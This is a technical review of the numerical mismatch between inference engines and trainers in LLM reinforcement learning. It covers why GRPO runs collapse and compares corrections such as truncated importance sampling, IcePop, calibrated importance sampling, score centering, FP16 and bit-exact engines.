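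The right and wrong answers' contributions to the expected gradient point in the same direction, so dropping the wrong answers after computing the advantages only shortens the expected gradient for that prompt. The gradient keeps 75% of its length at a success rate of $P=0.25$ but only 10% at $P=0.9$, so the filter shifts weight from easy prompts to hard ones. Dropping the wrong answers before computing the advantages is worse, because the remaining rewards are all equal and the prompt contributes no gradient. Dropping a group whose rewards were all equal before any filtering loses no signal.

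The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that excluded answers that hit the length limit before computing advantages. These answers usually got a reward of 0 because they had no final answer, even if they would have been right. With them excluded, accuracy on the remaining answers kept rising, but accuracy on all answers fell and the share of truncated answers grew. A likely reason is that the model was no longer penalized for running out of space. The final training run did not exclude truncated answers.

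A team that had logged only the accepted answers would have thought it had succeeded. A team can detect this problem by comparing the rollouts that started with those used to compute the loss, first checking that `len(trained) == len(started)`. If the counts differ, comparing the average reward and length of the two sets shows whether rollouts were dropped selectively. Rollouts dropped by accident need the same check, because timeouts and out-of-memory errors are more likely to remove long answers than short ones.

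To fix this, Li and colleagues recommend forming batches independently of the outcome. For example, the software can assign each rollout to a batch when it starts and wait until the whole batch has finished. This leaves hardware idle while the longest answers finish, which developers were trying to avoid by deferring those answers.

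## Can such small disagreements ruin a training run?

A training run can learn steadily for hundreds of steps and then lose most of its reward in a few dozen. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this in four GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools. The gradients suddenly became huge and the model collapsed. The usual fixes did not help. Reusing rollouts could not be the cause, because some of the runs made only one update per batch. Liu and colleagues began to suspect the inference engine.

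Ruling out other causes in this way is weak evidence that the mismatch makes runs collapse. A high learning rate or a badly designed reward can also make a run collapse, and the mismatch may grow because the model is already going wrong. The post now has a note that a revised version limits its claims to the runs that support them. A convincing test has to remove the mismatch and change nothing else.

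### An engine without the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* made this comparison with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. Its first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch. REINFORCE has no importance ratio or clipping, either of which could hide or distort the effect of the mismatch.

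The larger experiment trained the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM as the engine, the model improved until step 280 and then got worse, whereas it kept improving with VeXact.

| Engine | Training reward | Reward on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
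| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller dense model, showed the same pattern under REINFORCE. The reward and gradients were unstable with vLLM and much steadier with VeXact.

The paper then turned to GRPO, which most developers use in practice. Each batch was now used for four updates, so the loss needed $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which either the trainer or the engine can supply. With VeXact, both give the same value.

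| Engine and source of $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ | Training reward of Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stays around 0.93 |
| vLLM, trainer recomputes the value | Falls from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovers, then drops from step 1,610 to almost zero by step 1,665 |
| vLLM, engine reports the value | Falls to about 0.4 and does not reach zero |

The GRPO results are unlikely to be due to chance. VeXact was also the more stable engine in repeat comparisons with two more random seeds, with Llama-3.2-1B, and with a second set of problems. However, these repeats all used small models, and the result for the 30-billion-parameter model comes from one run per engine. The paper covers only mathematical tasks and leaves programming to later work.

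In a shorter, independent experiment, Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One set of runs sampled from a BF16 engine and another from an FP8 engine, whose log-probabilities differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 per token. Without any correction, the FP8 runs ended at 26.4% accuracy and the BF16 runs at 46.5%, averaged over three runs each.

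Li, Zhou and Lan measured the KL divergence between the FP8 and BF16 models and compared it with the divergence between two BF16 models from separate runs. Halfway through, at step 20, the damage was hard to see because the FP8-BF16 divergence was only 1.6 times as large. At step 40 it was 12.7 times as large.

### Why both versions of the ratio fail

Suppose the model is at a point where tokens A and B lead to the right answer equally often. The trainer gives each token 50%, but the engine gives A 60% and B 40%. The text so far is good, so the expected advantage is positive, say +1, for either token. Since neither token is better, a correct update would leave their probabilities unchanged on average.

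If the trainer recomputes $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, both ratios are exactly 1 at the first update, so the loss doesn't correct for the mismatch that shaped the sample. The raw score of A then moves by +0.1, which is its share of the samples (0.6) minus the trainer's probability for it (0.5). A becomes more likely only because the engine drew it more often. If $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ comes from the engine instead, the ratios of 0.83 and 1.25 compensate for this, unless clipping interferes.

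| Source of $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Average push on A's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | 1 | 1 | +0.10 |
| Engine, no clipping | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Engine, clipping above 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.25, so B drops out | +0.25 |

In the last row, a disagreement between two programs triggers the clip as if the policy had already moved. The clip removes B's contribution, and the push towards A is larger than with the wrong denominator. In a dense model, a gap this wide is rare, so clipping would distort only a small share of tokens.

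The *Diagnosing* paper looked for the first error in its GRPO runs by measuring $-(\rho-1)A$ for each token, where $\rho$ is the probability ratio and $A$ the advantage. This quantity has the same gradient as the unclipped loss but is zero when the token's probability has not changed. With vLLM, it stayed near zero when the denominator of $\rho$ was the engine's probability. When the denominator was the trainer's probability, the values for positive and negative advantages separated, and the upward shift was largest for negative advantages. Random noise would have affected both signs alike. The skew appeared while the run's KL estimates still looked normal.

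Using the engine's value corrects the denominator, but the numerator and the gradient still come from the trainer. An update can therefore improve the policy that the trainer computes without improving the one that the engine samples from. The *Diagnosing* paper attributes the slow decline to 0.4 to this mismatch, citing the small test in which 17.3% of tokens moved against the sign of their advantage. That test covered only ten steps on easier problems, so it shows that such updates occur, but not that they caused the decline hundreds of steps later.

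### How a small push adds up

A single push of 0.1 would do little harm, but the system copies the new weights to the engine after each update, and the engine's error then shifts the new probabilities too. In the example, the engine multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. By the time the trainer has moved from 50% to 60%, the engine has moved from 60% to 69%, so the trainer never catches up.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026) call this push "drift" in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Drift moves the trainer's probabilities towards the engine's after text that is leading to a right answer, and away from them after a mistake. Subtracting the group's average reward shrinks drift but doesn't remove it.

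One experiment tested this idea by adding a fixed random offset to the engine's weights while training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the model only imitates successful rollouts. Training with these rewards was stable when the engine kept its original weights throughout. When the engine received the trainer's weights after every step, the same rewards gave the least stable training of the three reward schemes tested. The engine disagreed with the trainer in both cases, which suggests that copying the weights caused the instability.

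In tests with Qwen3-0.6B, one training method collapsed sooner as the offset grew, at about step 160 with the smallest of three offsets, step 80 with the next and step 20 with the largest. But the offset is an artificial error that always points the same way. Ordinary rounding errors may favour A in one sentence and B in the next, in which case their effects would partly cancel.

### Does a lower learning rate cure the problem?

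*Beyond Precision* argues that the mismatch is a problem of optimization. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with vLLM as the engine and FSDP as the trainer. It used each batch of rollouts for only one update. To track the mismatch, it compared the two programs' log-probabilities for each whole answer and averaged the absolute differences.

At a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the smaller model's accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. The gradients also grew, which the paper interprets as noise because the useful part of the gradient should shrink as the model learns to solve the training problems. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed low. This slower run made a sudden jump around step 1,500, so it did not just follow the same course as the faster run at a slower pace.

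Training at a tenth of the learning rate from the start would waste the early steps, when nothing is going wrong. Training therefore starts at the full rate, which is halved at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of the original. The paper bases the interval on a jump in answer length, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, that came long before the collapse.

| Model | Step at which answers got longer | Steps between halvings | Result |
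|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 110 | 125 | Stable |
| | | 204 | Stable and slightly better |
| | | 250 | Collapsed later than at a constant rate |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90 | 100 | Nearly as good as 160 |
| | | 160 | Best |
| | | 204 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

The resulting rule multiplies the step of the jump by 1.8, which gives steps 198 and 162. Two models are little evidence for a rule, but the schedule worked in several settings. It also stabilized an FP16 run, which had collapsed much like the BF16 run despite FP16's greater precision, and a run in which one of the usual corrections had failed.

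A standard inequality shows why smaller steps can help. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $b$ the bias of its estimate, $V$ the variance, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $L$ a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The expected gain in reward from one step is at least

$$\eta\left(1-\tfrac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|g\|^2+\eta(1-L\eta)\,g\cdot b-\tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\left(\|b\|^2+V\right)$$

The first term is the progress and the last is the amount subtracted for noise. Reducing $\eta$ to a tenth reduces the progress to roughly a tenth but the noise term to a hundredth. Suppose $\|g\|^2=1$, $b=0$, $V=30$ and $L\eta=0.1$. The sum is then 0.95 − 1.5, or −0.55, times $\eta$, so the step may lower the reward. With a tenth of the learning rate, the sum is 0.995 − 0.15, or +0.845, times the new $\eta$, so the expected reward must rise.

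If the bias in the middle term points against the true gradient, lowering the learning rate shrinks its effect only as fast as it shrinks progress. A lower learning rate can therefore suppress noise, but it can't fix an update that points the wrong way on average. Drift is a bias of this kind, so a slower run would only delay the harm from it.

The schedule seems to do more than postpone the collapse, though. An earlier version of *Beyond Precision*, a blog post from December 2025, reports that a decaying learning rate kept the mismatch low for close to 3,000 steps. If that run halved its rate every 204 steps, its learning rates add up to the equivalent of about 600 steps at the full rate, while the run with a constant rate collapsed after 300 to 400 steps.

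### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts mostly agree. If a collapse requires both a mismatch and large updates, removing either one will prevent it. The *Diagnosing* paper removed the mismatch, and *Beyond Precision* made the updates smaller.

*Beyond Precision* and the VeXact results conflict over the cause. *Beyond Precision* calls engineering fixes insufficient, but VeXact is such a fix, and it kept the reward stable in every reported comparison. *Beyond Precision* also has no run with matched engines. Its curves show that the mismatch and the loss of accuracy occur together, but this would also happen if bad updates damaged the model first and the damage then increased the mismatch. The case for the mismatch as a cause is stronger, because the VeXact experiments were meant to change nothing else. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with VeXact at the constant learning rate would test the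 rival explanation. If the model still collapsed at step 300, something other than the mismatch would have to be the cause.

Findings also appear to conflict on whether the mismatch grows. *Beyond Precision* reports a sharp rise, while Li, Zhou and Lan found that the numerical part stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training. But they limited their runs to 40 steps so that they could measure models before they collapsed. The mismatch may well stay constant in a healthy run and grow once the weights reach a region where rounding errors have larger effects. *Beyond Precision* hypothesizes that such a region exists but leaves the question open.

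Part of the rise could also come from how *Beyond Precision* defines its measure, which adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. Longer answers can therefore raise it even if the programs don't disagree more about each token. But answer length can't explain the timing, since the answers became longer about 200 steps before the collapse.

### Why some runs stay stable

Many runs with mismatched engines don't collapse. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with an FP8 engine and no correction, and training remained stable for 800 steps. It collapsed only when they also stored the engine's intermediate results for earlier tokens in a 4-bit format, in which case it collapsed within 200 steps. In the *Diagnosing* paper, however, a run with a closely related model and ordinary vLLM declined after step 280.

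Marek and Ryabinin cite one team whose FP8 runs were stable with a simple correction, and another whose runs diverged even with a BF16 engine and efforts to reduce the mismatch. They attribute such differences to the time drift needs to build up. In their view, a mild mismatch also does damage, but only after more steps. This explanation fits their experiment with three offsets, but it is hard to disprove because any stable run might have been too short. They also had trouble finding natural settings where the mismatch was severe enough to separate the better methods within a few GPU-hours, so they deliberately made it worse. Researchers who study collapses usually start with a run that collapsed, so the literature may make collapse look more common than it is.

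Answer length could explain some of the difference. Marek and Ryabinin say their main results come from short sequences, whereas the *Diagnosing* paper allowed more than 20,000 tokens. The two experiments also used different data and software, so the comparison is only suggestive, but there is a mathematical reason to expect long answers to be more vulnerable.

### Why long answers are more exposed

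Each token the engine chooses becomes part of the context for every later token, so a small difference at the start of an answer changes which continuations the trainer receives. *Beyond Precision* uses this effect to bound the bias of the gradient.

Let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two programs' next-token distributions, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. At position $t$, counting from zero, the programs differ by at most $2\Delta$ in their choice of the token. They differ by at most $2t\Delta$ in the distribution of the text before it, since each earlier token can add another $2\Delta$. If rewards are 0 or 1 and no token's log-probability has a gradient longer than $B$, the bias for an answer of $T$ tokens is at most

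$$B\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(2\Delta+2t\Delta)=B\Delta\,T(T+1)$$

The limit grows with the square of the answer length. When answers in the *Beyond Precision* runs went from 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, the limit became 9 to 16 times as large, even with the same disagreement per token.

Almost all of the sum comes from the earlier text. At 4,096 tokens, the choice of the current token contributes only 0.05%. Methods that reweight each token by its own ratio correct only for the choice of that token, and not for the engine having written the text before it. Consistent with this, Li and Liu (2025) find that token-level weights still have a bias that can grow with $T^2$. The uncorrected earlier text is also another reason why using the engine's reported probabilities did not fix the GRPO run.

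The exact correction, which multiplies the ratios of all tokens in an answer, has no such bias, but Li and Liu show that its variance can grow exponentially with length. If the average squared ratio of a token is 1.001, the average squared weight of an answer is about 60 at 4,096 tokens and about 22,000 at 10,000 tokens, so a few answers would dominate the batch.

Trainers maximize an approximation of the expected reward. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large the error in that approximation could be. The classical theory limits the error to $T(T-1)\delta$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token. With $\delta=0.0001$, the limit is 0.99 for an answer of 100 tokens and 1,677 for one of 4,096 tokens. Since the reward can't exceed 1, a limit of 1,677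 guarantees nothing. The paper derives tighter limits, one of which grows with $T^{1.5}$ and comes to 35 for the 4,096-token answer. The lowest, which needs further assumptions about the whole answer, is 4.1, still more than the entire range of the reward.

These are all worst cases, because they apply the largest disagreement to every token and assume that the errors never cancel. Real disagreements are mostly tiny and go in both directions. In the FP8 runs of Li, Zhou and Lan, the two programs' log-probabilities for a long answer differed by 8.9 in total, a factor of more than 7,000 in probability. Once a correction had removed the drift, the remaining bias was no larger than the ordinary noise in the gradient. The quadratic limit is therefore only an upper bound on the harm from long answers. Runs with the same engine and different length limits would measure the actual harm.

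## Which corrections for the mismatch work, and what do they cost?

Developers can correct for the mismatch or remove it. A correction reweights the samples to bring the update closer to the one the trainer's own samples would have produced. Removal changes the arithmetic until the trainer and the inference engine agree. Corrections usually take fewer resources, but they repair only the gradient. The finished model still runs on the inference engine, and *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best weights for the trainer aren't necessarily the best for the engine.

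### Why exact weights are too noisy

Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the engine writes answer $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that the trainer assigns to it. Multiplying each answer's contribution by $p(y)/q(y)$ gives

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=\sum_y p(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)$$

The left side is the average over the engine's answers, and the right side is the policy gradient the trainer should follow. The engine's probability cancels, so the weighted gradient is unbiased however large the mismatch is, as long as the engine can generate every answer that has nonzero probability under the trainer.

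The weight $p(y)/q(y)$ is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches compound over a long answer. If every ratio in an 8,000-token answer were 1.001, its weight would be about 3,000. But the weights must average 1 over the engine's answers, because $\sum_y q(y)\,p(y)/q(y)=\sum_y p(y)=1$, so a few answers get huge weights while many get weights near zero.

The effective sample size, which equals 1 divided by the average squared weight, measures this loss as the share of a batch that effectively remains after weighting. If the tokens' log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the effective sample size is 82% for answers of 500 tokens but only 4% for answers of 8,000 tokens. A batch of 500 of the longer answers would then be equivalent to about 20 equally weighted ones.

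Most trainers therefore weight each token by its own ratio $k$, even though this doesn't correct for the earlier text. In mixture-of-experts models, even single ratios can be too noisy. Yu and colleagues measured the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ by which a token's odds differ between the two programs in such a model after RL training. It averaged 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. The ratios themselves were less extreme, because a shift in the odds hardly changes the probability of a likely token. Still, the theoretical limit on the gradient's noise was more than 20 times as high with the weights as without them.

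### Limiting the weight of each token

Truncated importance sampling (TIS), the correction that Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced for this mismatch, puts a cap $C$ on the ratio:

$$w=\min(k,\,C)$$

Yao and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, with 32 GPUs. For some tokens, the engine gave a probability of 1 and the trainer a probability of 0, so the weight is 0 and the token drops out of the update. Within 17 days of the first version of the post, the libraries slime, verl, OAT, SkyRL and OpenRLHF had all adopted the correction. verl uses $C=2$ by default. According to Qi and colleagues, the correction can prolong training, but later work found that it doesn't fully stabilize training.

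IcePop drops a token when the two programs disagree too much:

$$w=\begin{cases}k & \text{if } 0.5\le k\le 5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A related method, KPop, drops a token when the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities for it exceeds a limit.

Both TIS and IcePop apply the same limits to likely and unlikely tokens. But the same shift in the log-odds changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token, so a fixed limit mostly affects unlikely tokens. Calibrated importance sampling (CIS), the method of Yu and colleagues, limits the shift instead. It caps $e^{\varepsilon}$ at $1+\lambda$. Putting this into the identity $k=p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability of the token, gives

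$$w=\min\big(k,\;1+\lambda(1-p)\big)$$

With the chosen setting of $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 1.02 for a token with probability $p=0.99$, 2.15 at $p=0.5$, and 3.07 at $p=0.1$. For almost certain tokens, the cap is so close to 1 that rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities would trigger it. The software therefore treats $1-p$ as at least 0.005. Without this floor, one model's average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%, which was lower than its accuracy when trained without a correction.

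Neither TIS nor CIS raises small ratios, because small ratios add almost no variance. In the trained mixture-of-experts model, tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance.

### Rejecting whole answers

Sequence-level methods apply a single correction to each whole answer. One version multiplies the ratios of all tokens in the answer and uses the product as the answer's weight, but discards the answer if the product is too large. Qi and colleagues describe training with this method as more stable than with token-level truncation, but slow because the products vary so much.

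Another version uses the ratios only to decide whether to keep the answer. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* computes $k-1-\log k$ for each token, which is zero when the engines agree, and rejects the answer if the combined value exceeds 0.001. The paper's formula sums over tokens, so an answer of 8,192 tokens, the longest allowed, would pass only if its log-ratios were typically below about 0.0005. That seems too strict for engines that disagree visibly, so the software probably averages over tokens instead, which would allow log-ratios of about 0.045.

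Whether the limit applies to a sum or an average also affects which answers are kept. A sum grows with length, so a fixed limit rejects more long answers than short ones, and the batch no longer represents what the policy writes. An average avoids most of this, but a single extreme token can still get a short answer rejected. In both cases, the time the engine spent generating rejected answers is wasted.

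### Subtracting the drift

Score centering uses no ratios. The gradient of a token's log-probability, also called its score, averages to zero over the trainer's own samples but not over the engine's. This leftover average causes the drift described in the previous section. Marek and Ryabinin subtract it:

$$\tilde s=\nabla\log p(y_t)-\sum_v q_v\,\nabla\log p_v$$

Here $y_t$ is the sampled token, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $q_v$ and $p_v$ are the probabilities of token $v$ in the engine and the trainer.

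In the earlier example, the trainer gives tokens A and B 50% each, but the engine draws A 60% of the time. A's raw score rises by 0.5 when A is drawn and falls by 0.5 when B is drawn, which causes the unwanted average push of +0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from each step changes the steps to +0.4 and −0.6, which average to zero (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0).

The correction should preserve the useful part of the update. Suppose only token A leads to the right answer, so A has an advantage of +1 and B has 0. The trainer's own samples would raise A's score by 0.25 on average. The engine's samples raise it by 0.30 without a correction and by 0.24 with score centering. A small error remains because the engine's probabilities still determine how often each token appears. This error matters when the engine's weights are badly out of date, and score centering then works better combined with importance weights.

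A baseline that predicted the expected reward at every point in the text would also cancel the drift. GRPO can't do this because it uses the same baseline for the whole answer.

Score centering needs the engine's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which would take about 20 terabytes to store for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer. For the same answers, this needs about 34 gigabytes if each probability and each token id takes four bytes. Storing 32 tokens per position worked equally well in all their tests. Their run times were within 1% of those of the other methods, but they used their own engine and did not measure the added time in vLLM or SGLang.

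### The same two tokens under four corrections

Suppose the engine samples a likely token and an unlikely one, both with an advantage of +1. The trainer gives the likely token a probability of 90% and the engine gives it 60%, so its ratio is 1.5. For the unlikely token, these probabilities are 12% and 2%, so its ratio is 6. The table shows how much each token's raw score rises with a step size of 1.

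| Method | Likely token | Rise in its score | Unlikely token | Rise in its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Weight 1 | 0.10 | Weight 1 | 0.88 |
| Exact token weight | Weight 1.5 | 0.15 | Weight 6 | 5.28 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | Keeps 1.5 | 0.15 | Shrinks to 2 | 1.76 |
| IcePop | Keeps 1.5 | 0.15 | Drops it | 0 |
| CIS | Shrinks to 1.23 | 0.12 | Shrinks to 3.02 | 2.66 |
| Score centering | No weight, subtracts the average | 0.40 | No weight, subtracts the average | 0.98 |

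CIS sets a lower cap than TIS for the likely token and a higher cap for the unlikely one. The caps are equal at a probability of about 57%.

The large value for score centering on the likely token is correct. Without a correction, this token's score rises by 0.10 in the 60% of cases where the engine samples it, and falls by 0.90 otherwise. If all tokens are equally good, the average change should be zero, but it is −0.30. Score centering changes the steps to +0.40 and −0.60, which average to zero over the engine's samples. A single step cannot exceed the advantage, so score centering avoids the extreme updates of exact weights without needing a cap.

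Sequence rejection would average $k-1-\log k$ over the whole answer. In a 1,000-token answer where every other token matches exactly, the unlikely token would raise the average to about 0.003, so a trainer with a limit of 0.001 would discard the whole answer. If the likely token were the only mismatch instead, the average would be about 0.0001 and the trainer would keep the answer.

### Results under mild and severe mismatch

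Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics, with three runs for each method. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematical benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
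| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| KPop | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
| Rejection by the product of ratios | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| FP16 in both programs | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The uncorrected runs improved on the original models, so the mismatch did only mild damage here. CIS scored highest on all three models, but it led the next-best method by at most 0.7 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. The lead also depends on $\lambda$. On the first model, the other positive values of $\lambda$ that Yu and colleagues tried gave scores between 32.5 and 34.1, slightly below IcePop's score.

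Some of Yu and colleagues' results don't fit the theory behind the method. Setting $\lambda$ to zero, which caps every ratio at 1, reduced the first model's accuracy to 8.8%. Keeping the normal cap but also raising very small ratios reduced it to 6.0%. They conclude that a correction should not change small ratios. But in both cases every weight lay between 1, the value without a correction, and $k$, the exact value. Using 1 for every weight gave more than 30% accuracy, and so did using $k$. A theory based only on bias and noise doesn't explain why the weights in between did so much worse.

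The methods differed much more under the severe mismatch that Marek and Ryabinin created for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Their uncorrected run with an 8-bit engine was stable and reached 58% accuracy on its training problems. When intermediate results were in a 4-bit floating-point format, the uncorrected run collapsed and IcePop collapsed late in training, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. Integer formats of 8 and 4 bits made the mismatch worse, and score centering reached 30%, TIS 12%, and every other method less than 5%. Score centering and TIS had three to five runs each in these last two tests, but most other methods had only one.

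Li and colleagues tested both leading methods independently in their 40-step runs with an 8-bit engine. TIS raised the final accuracy from 26.4% to 43.2%, and score centering raised it to 46.5%, the same as with an ordinary BF16 engine. Combining the two gave 46.0%. Models trained with any of these corrections differed from normally trained models about as much as normally trained models differed from each other.

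IcePop beat TIS on two of Yu and colleagues' three models but did worse under severe quantization, probably because it discards more tokens as the mismatch grows, while TIS keeps them at a reduced weight. The evidence for score centering is strongest when an engine uses very low precision. Yu and colleagues didn't test score centering, and neither Marek and Ryabinin nor Li and colleagues tested CIS, so it is unclear which of the two is better for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

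### What the weights cost

All the ratio methods need the engine's log-probabilities, which the engine can record while sampling. A trainer that also recomputes the old log-probabilities has to run each answer through the model once more before the update. Qi and colleagues estimate that this extra pass takes about 25% of training time, assuming that the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes twice as long as the forward pass. An ordinary update then takes three units of time and the extra pass takes one, so the extra pass adds a third to the trainer's work and makes up a quarter of the total. The estimate doesn't include the time the engine needs to generate the answers.

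A trainer can avoid the extra pass by dividing its current probability directly by the engine's. Clipping then applies to numerical disagreement as if it were a change in the policy, which causes the distortions described in the previous section. Many GRPO systems already make the extra pass for their ordinary loss, so TIS or CIS adds almost no overhead.

### Switching to FP16

Qi and colleagues argue that BF16's low precision is the root cause of the mismatch, and they recommend the more precise FP16 for both programs. They sampled 32 answers to each question in two mathematics competitions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then recomputed the probabilities in the trainer. The two programs agreed much more closely in FP16 than in BF16. FP16 did not improve the answers themselves. On AIME 2024, with up to 32,000 tokens, the model scored 29.9% in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16.

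They also report more stable training and higher rewards with FP16 across five RL algorithms and several model families, including a 14-billion-parameter dense model and a mixture-of-experts model. They confirmed the results in two training libraries. The *Diagnosing* paper says that a 2026 Hugging Face account of TRL also found FP16 helpful.

FP16 did less well in other experiments. In Yu and colleagues' table, it is at most 0.3 points better than no correction, and a run in *Beyond Precision* collapsed despite using it. FP16 reduces rounding errors, but the two programs still add numbers in different orders, and in a mixture-of-experts model even a tiny difference can change which expert is selected. FP16 may therefore help more with dense models, but Qi and colleagues' mixture-of-experts result is evidence against such a simple rule.

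Switching from BF16 to FP16 takes only a few lines of code, but FP16 can't represent very small gradients accurately. Training software therefore multiplies the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same number before the update. If a gradient overflows, the software lowers the multiplier. When many GPUs share the work, they all have to check for overflow before each update, a step that isn't necessary with BF16. FP16 also doesn't help if the engine stores its weights in 8 bits.

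### Matching the last layer and the experts

The developers of MiniMax-M1 computed the last layer in FP32, which leaves errors from earlier layers in place. Qi and colleagues cite two reports that this change did not prevent collapse. It can still be necessary alongside other fixes, as it was when PipelineRL moved to a new version of vLLM.

Router replay addresses the jumps in mixture-of-experts models. The engine records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones instead of running its own selection, so a small numerical difference can no longer send a token through different experts. For a model like Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which selects four experts in each of 24 layers, the engine has to store and transfer 96 choices per token.

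Replay should shrink the largest disagreements but not remove the small ones, because the remaining arithmetic can still differ. Marek and Ryabinin call it preferable in practice, but neither they nor Yu and colleagues used it in their experiments. Their results therefore show how well corrections work when the programs may choose different experts. The gaps between methods could be smaller with replay.

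### Engines that match bit for bit

VeXact, the matched engine from the *Diagnosing* paper, eliminates the numerical difference, partly by never splitting the attention calculation for one token among several processor cores. Training therefore needs no cap or interval, and an update that improves the trainer's policy also improves the policy that the engine runs.

Fixed kernels slow generation because they can't adapt to the size of a batch. In Thinking Machines' test, they more than doubled generation time, and an improved attention kernel reduced the increase to about 60%. VeXact recovers some of the lost speed with standard techniques for faster generation, but the paper doesn't report how fast it is. Marek and Ryabinin consider it impractical to eliminate the mismatch completely, but the *Diagnosing* paper cites newer kernels, including those of DeepSeek-V4, as evidence that a fixed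 order of addition can be fast enough for large training runs.

Matching also restricts the choice of engine. Developers who want to generate text with 8-bit arithmetic would have to use the same arithmetic in the trainer. Even matched engines compute different probabilities when one has older weights.

### Which corrections come closest to a matched engine?

Even if a matched engine is too slow for everyday training, it shows what a correction should achieve. The *Diagnosing* paper used VeXact in this way to compare four corrections on Qwen3-1.7B, which had lost most of its reward when trained with GRPO and vLLM. Two corrections only rejected whole answers, and the other two also capped each token's ratio at 2.

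The rejection rule led to higher reward when it measured only the disagreement between the programs at the same weights than when it also counted how much the policy had changed since sampling. GRPO's clip already limits that change, so rejecting answers for it is partly redundant.

Combining token truncation with sequence rejection came closest to VeXact, and its reward curve closely followed that of the matched run. The formula used to measure an answer's disagreement made little difference. In the example with tokens A and B, truncation helps because the clipped ratio compares two values from the trainer and starts at 1, so the mismatch doesn't trigger clipping. The separate weights of 0.83 and 1.25, both below the cap, then cancel the unwanted push.

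No run used truncation without rejection, so the comparison doesn't show whether rejection added anything. The runs with truncation also took the old probability in the clipped ratio from the trainer, while the others took it from the engine, so part of the improvement may come from this change. The comparison covers one small model and math tasks, and the best combination could be different for a large mixture-of-experts model.

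The paper's limits of 2 and 0.001 come from earlier work. The paper warns that developers who choose such limits by looking only at the reward can't tell how closely the corrected run resembles one without a mismatch. They could find out by running a short comparison with a matched engine, then use the faster engine for the full run.

### Can a correction hide an ordinary bug?

Corrections act on any disagreement between the programs, whatever its cause. Marek and Ryabinin list hard-to-detect bugs in either program as a source of mismatch. A correction could therefore suppress the symptoms of a wrong chat template or a failed weight copy without fixing the bug.

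Suppose a template removes some text, so the trainer scores the first token of a turn after the wrong context. The engine gave the token a probability of 90%, but the trainer gives it 5%. With an advantage of +1, the token's raw score should rise by 0.10. Without a correction, it rises by 0.95, and many such tokens would make the gradient noticeably large. TIS and CIS multiply the step by 0.056, which reduces it to 0.05. IcePop drops the step, and score centering reduces it to 0.10. The gradient then looks normal again, but the trainer still teaches the model to write each later token after text that the engine never used.

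None of these papers introduced an ordinary bug to test whether a correction would hide it. In the closest experiment, Marek and Ryabinin added the same random offset to the engine's weights after every copy, which resembles a copying routine that makes the same mistake each time. With the largest of three offsets, training with TIS collapsed at about step 40, while score centering, alone or with importance weights, kept training stable. A stable run with a correction therefore doesn't prove that the engine has the right weights.

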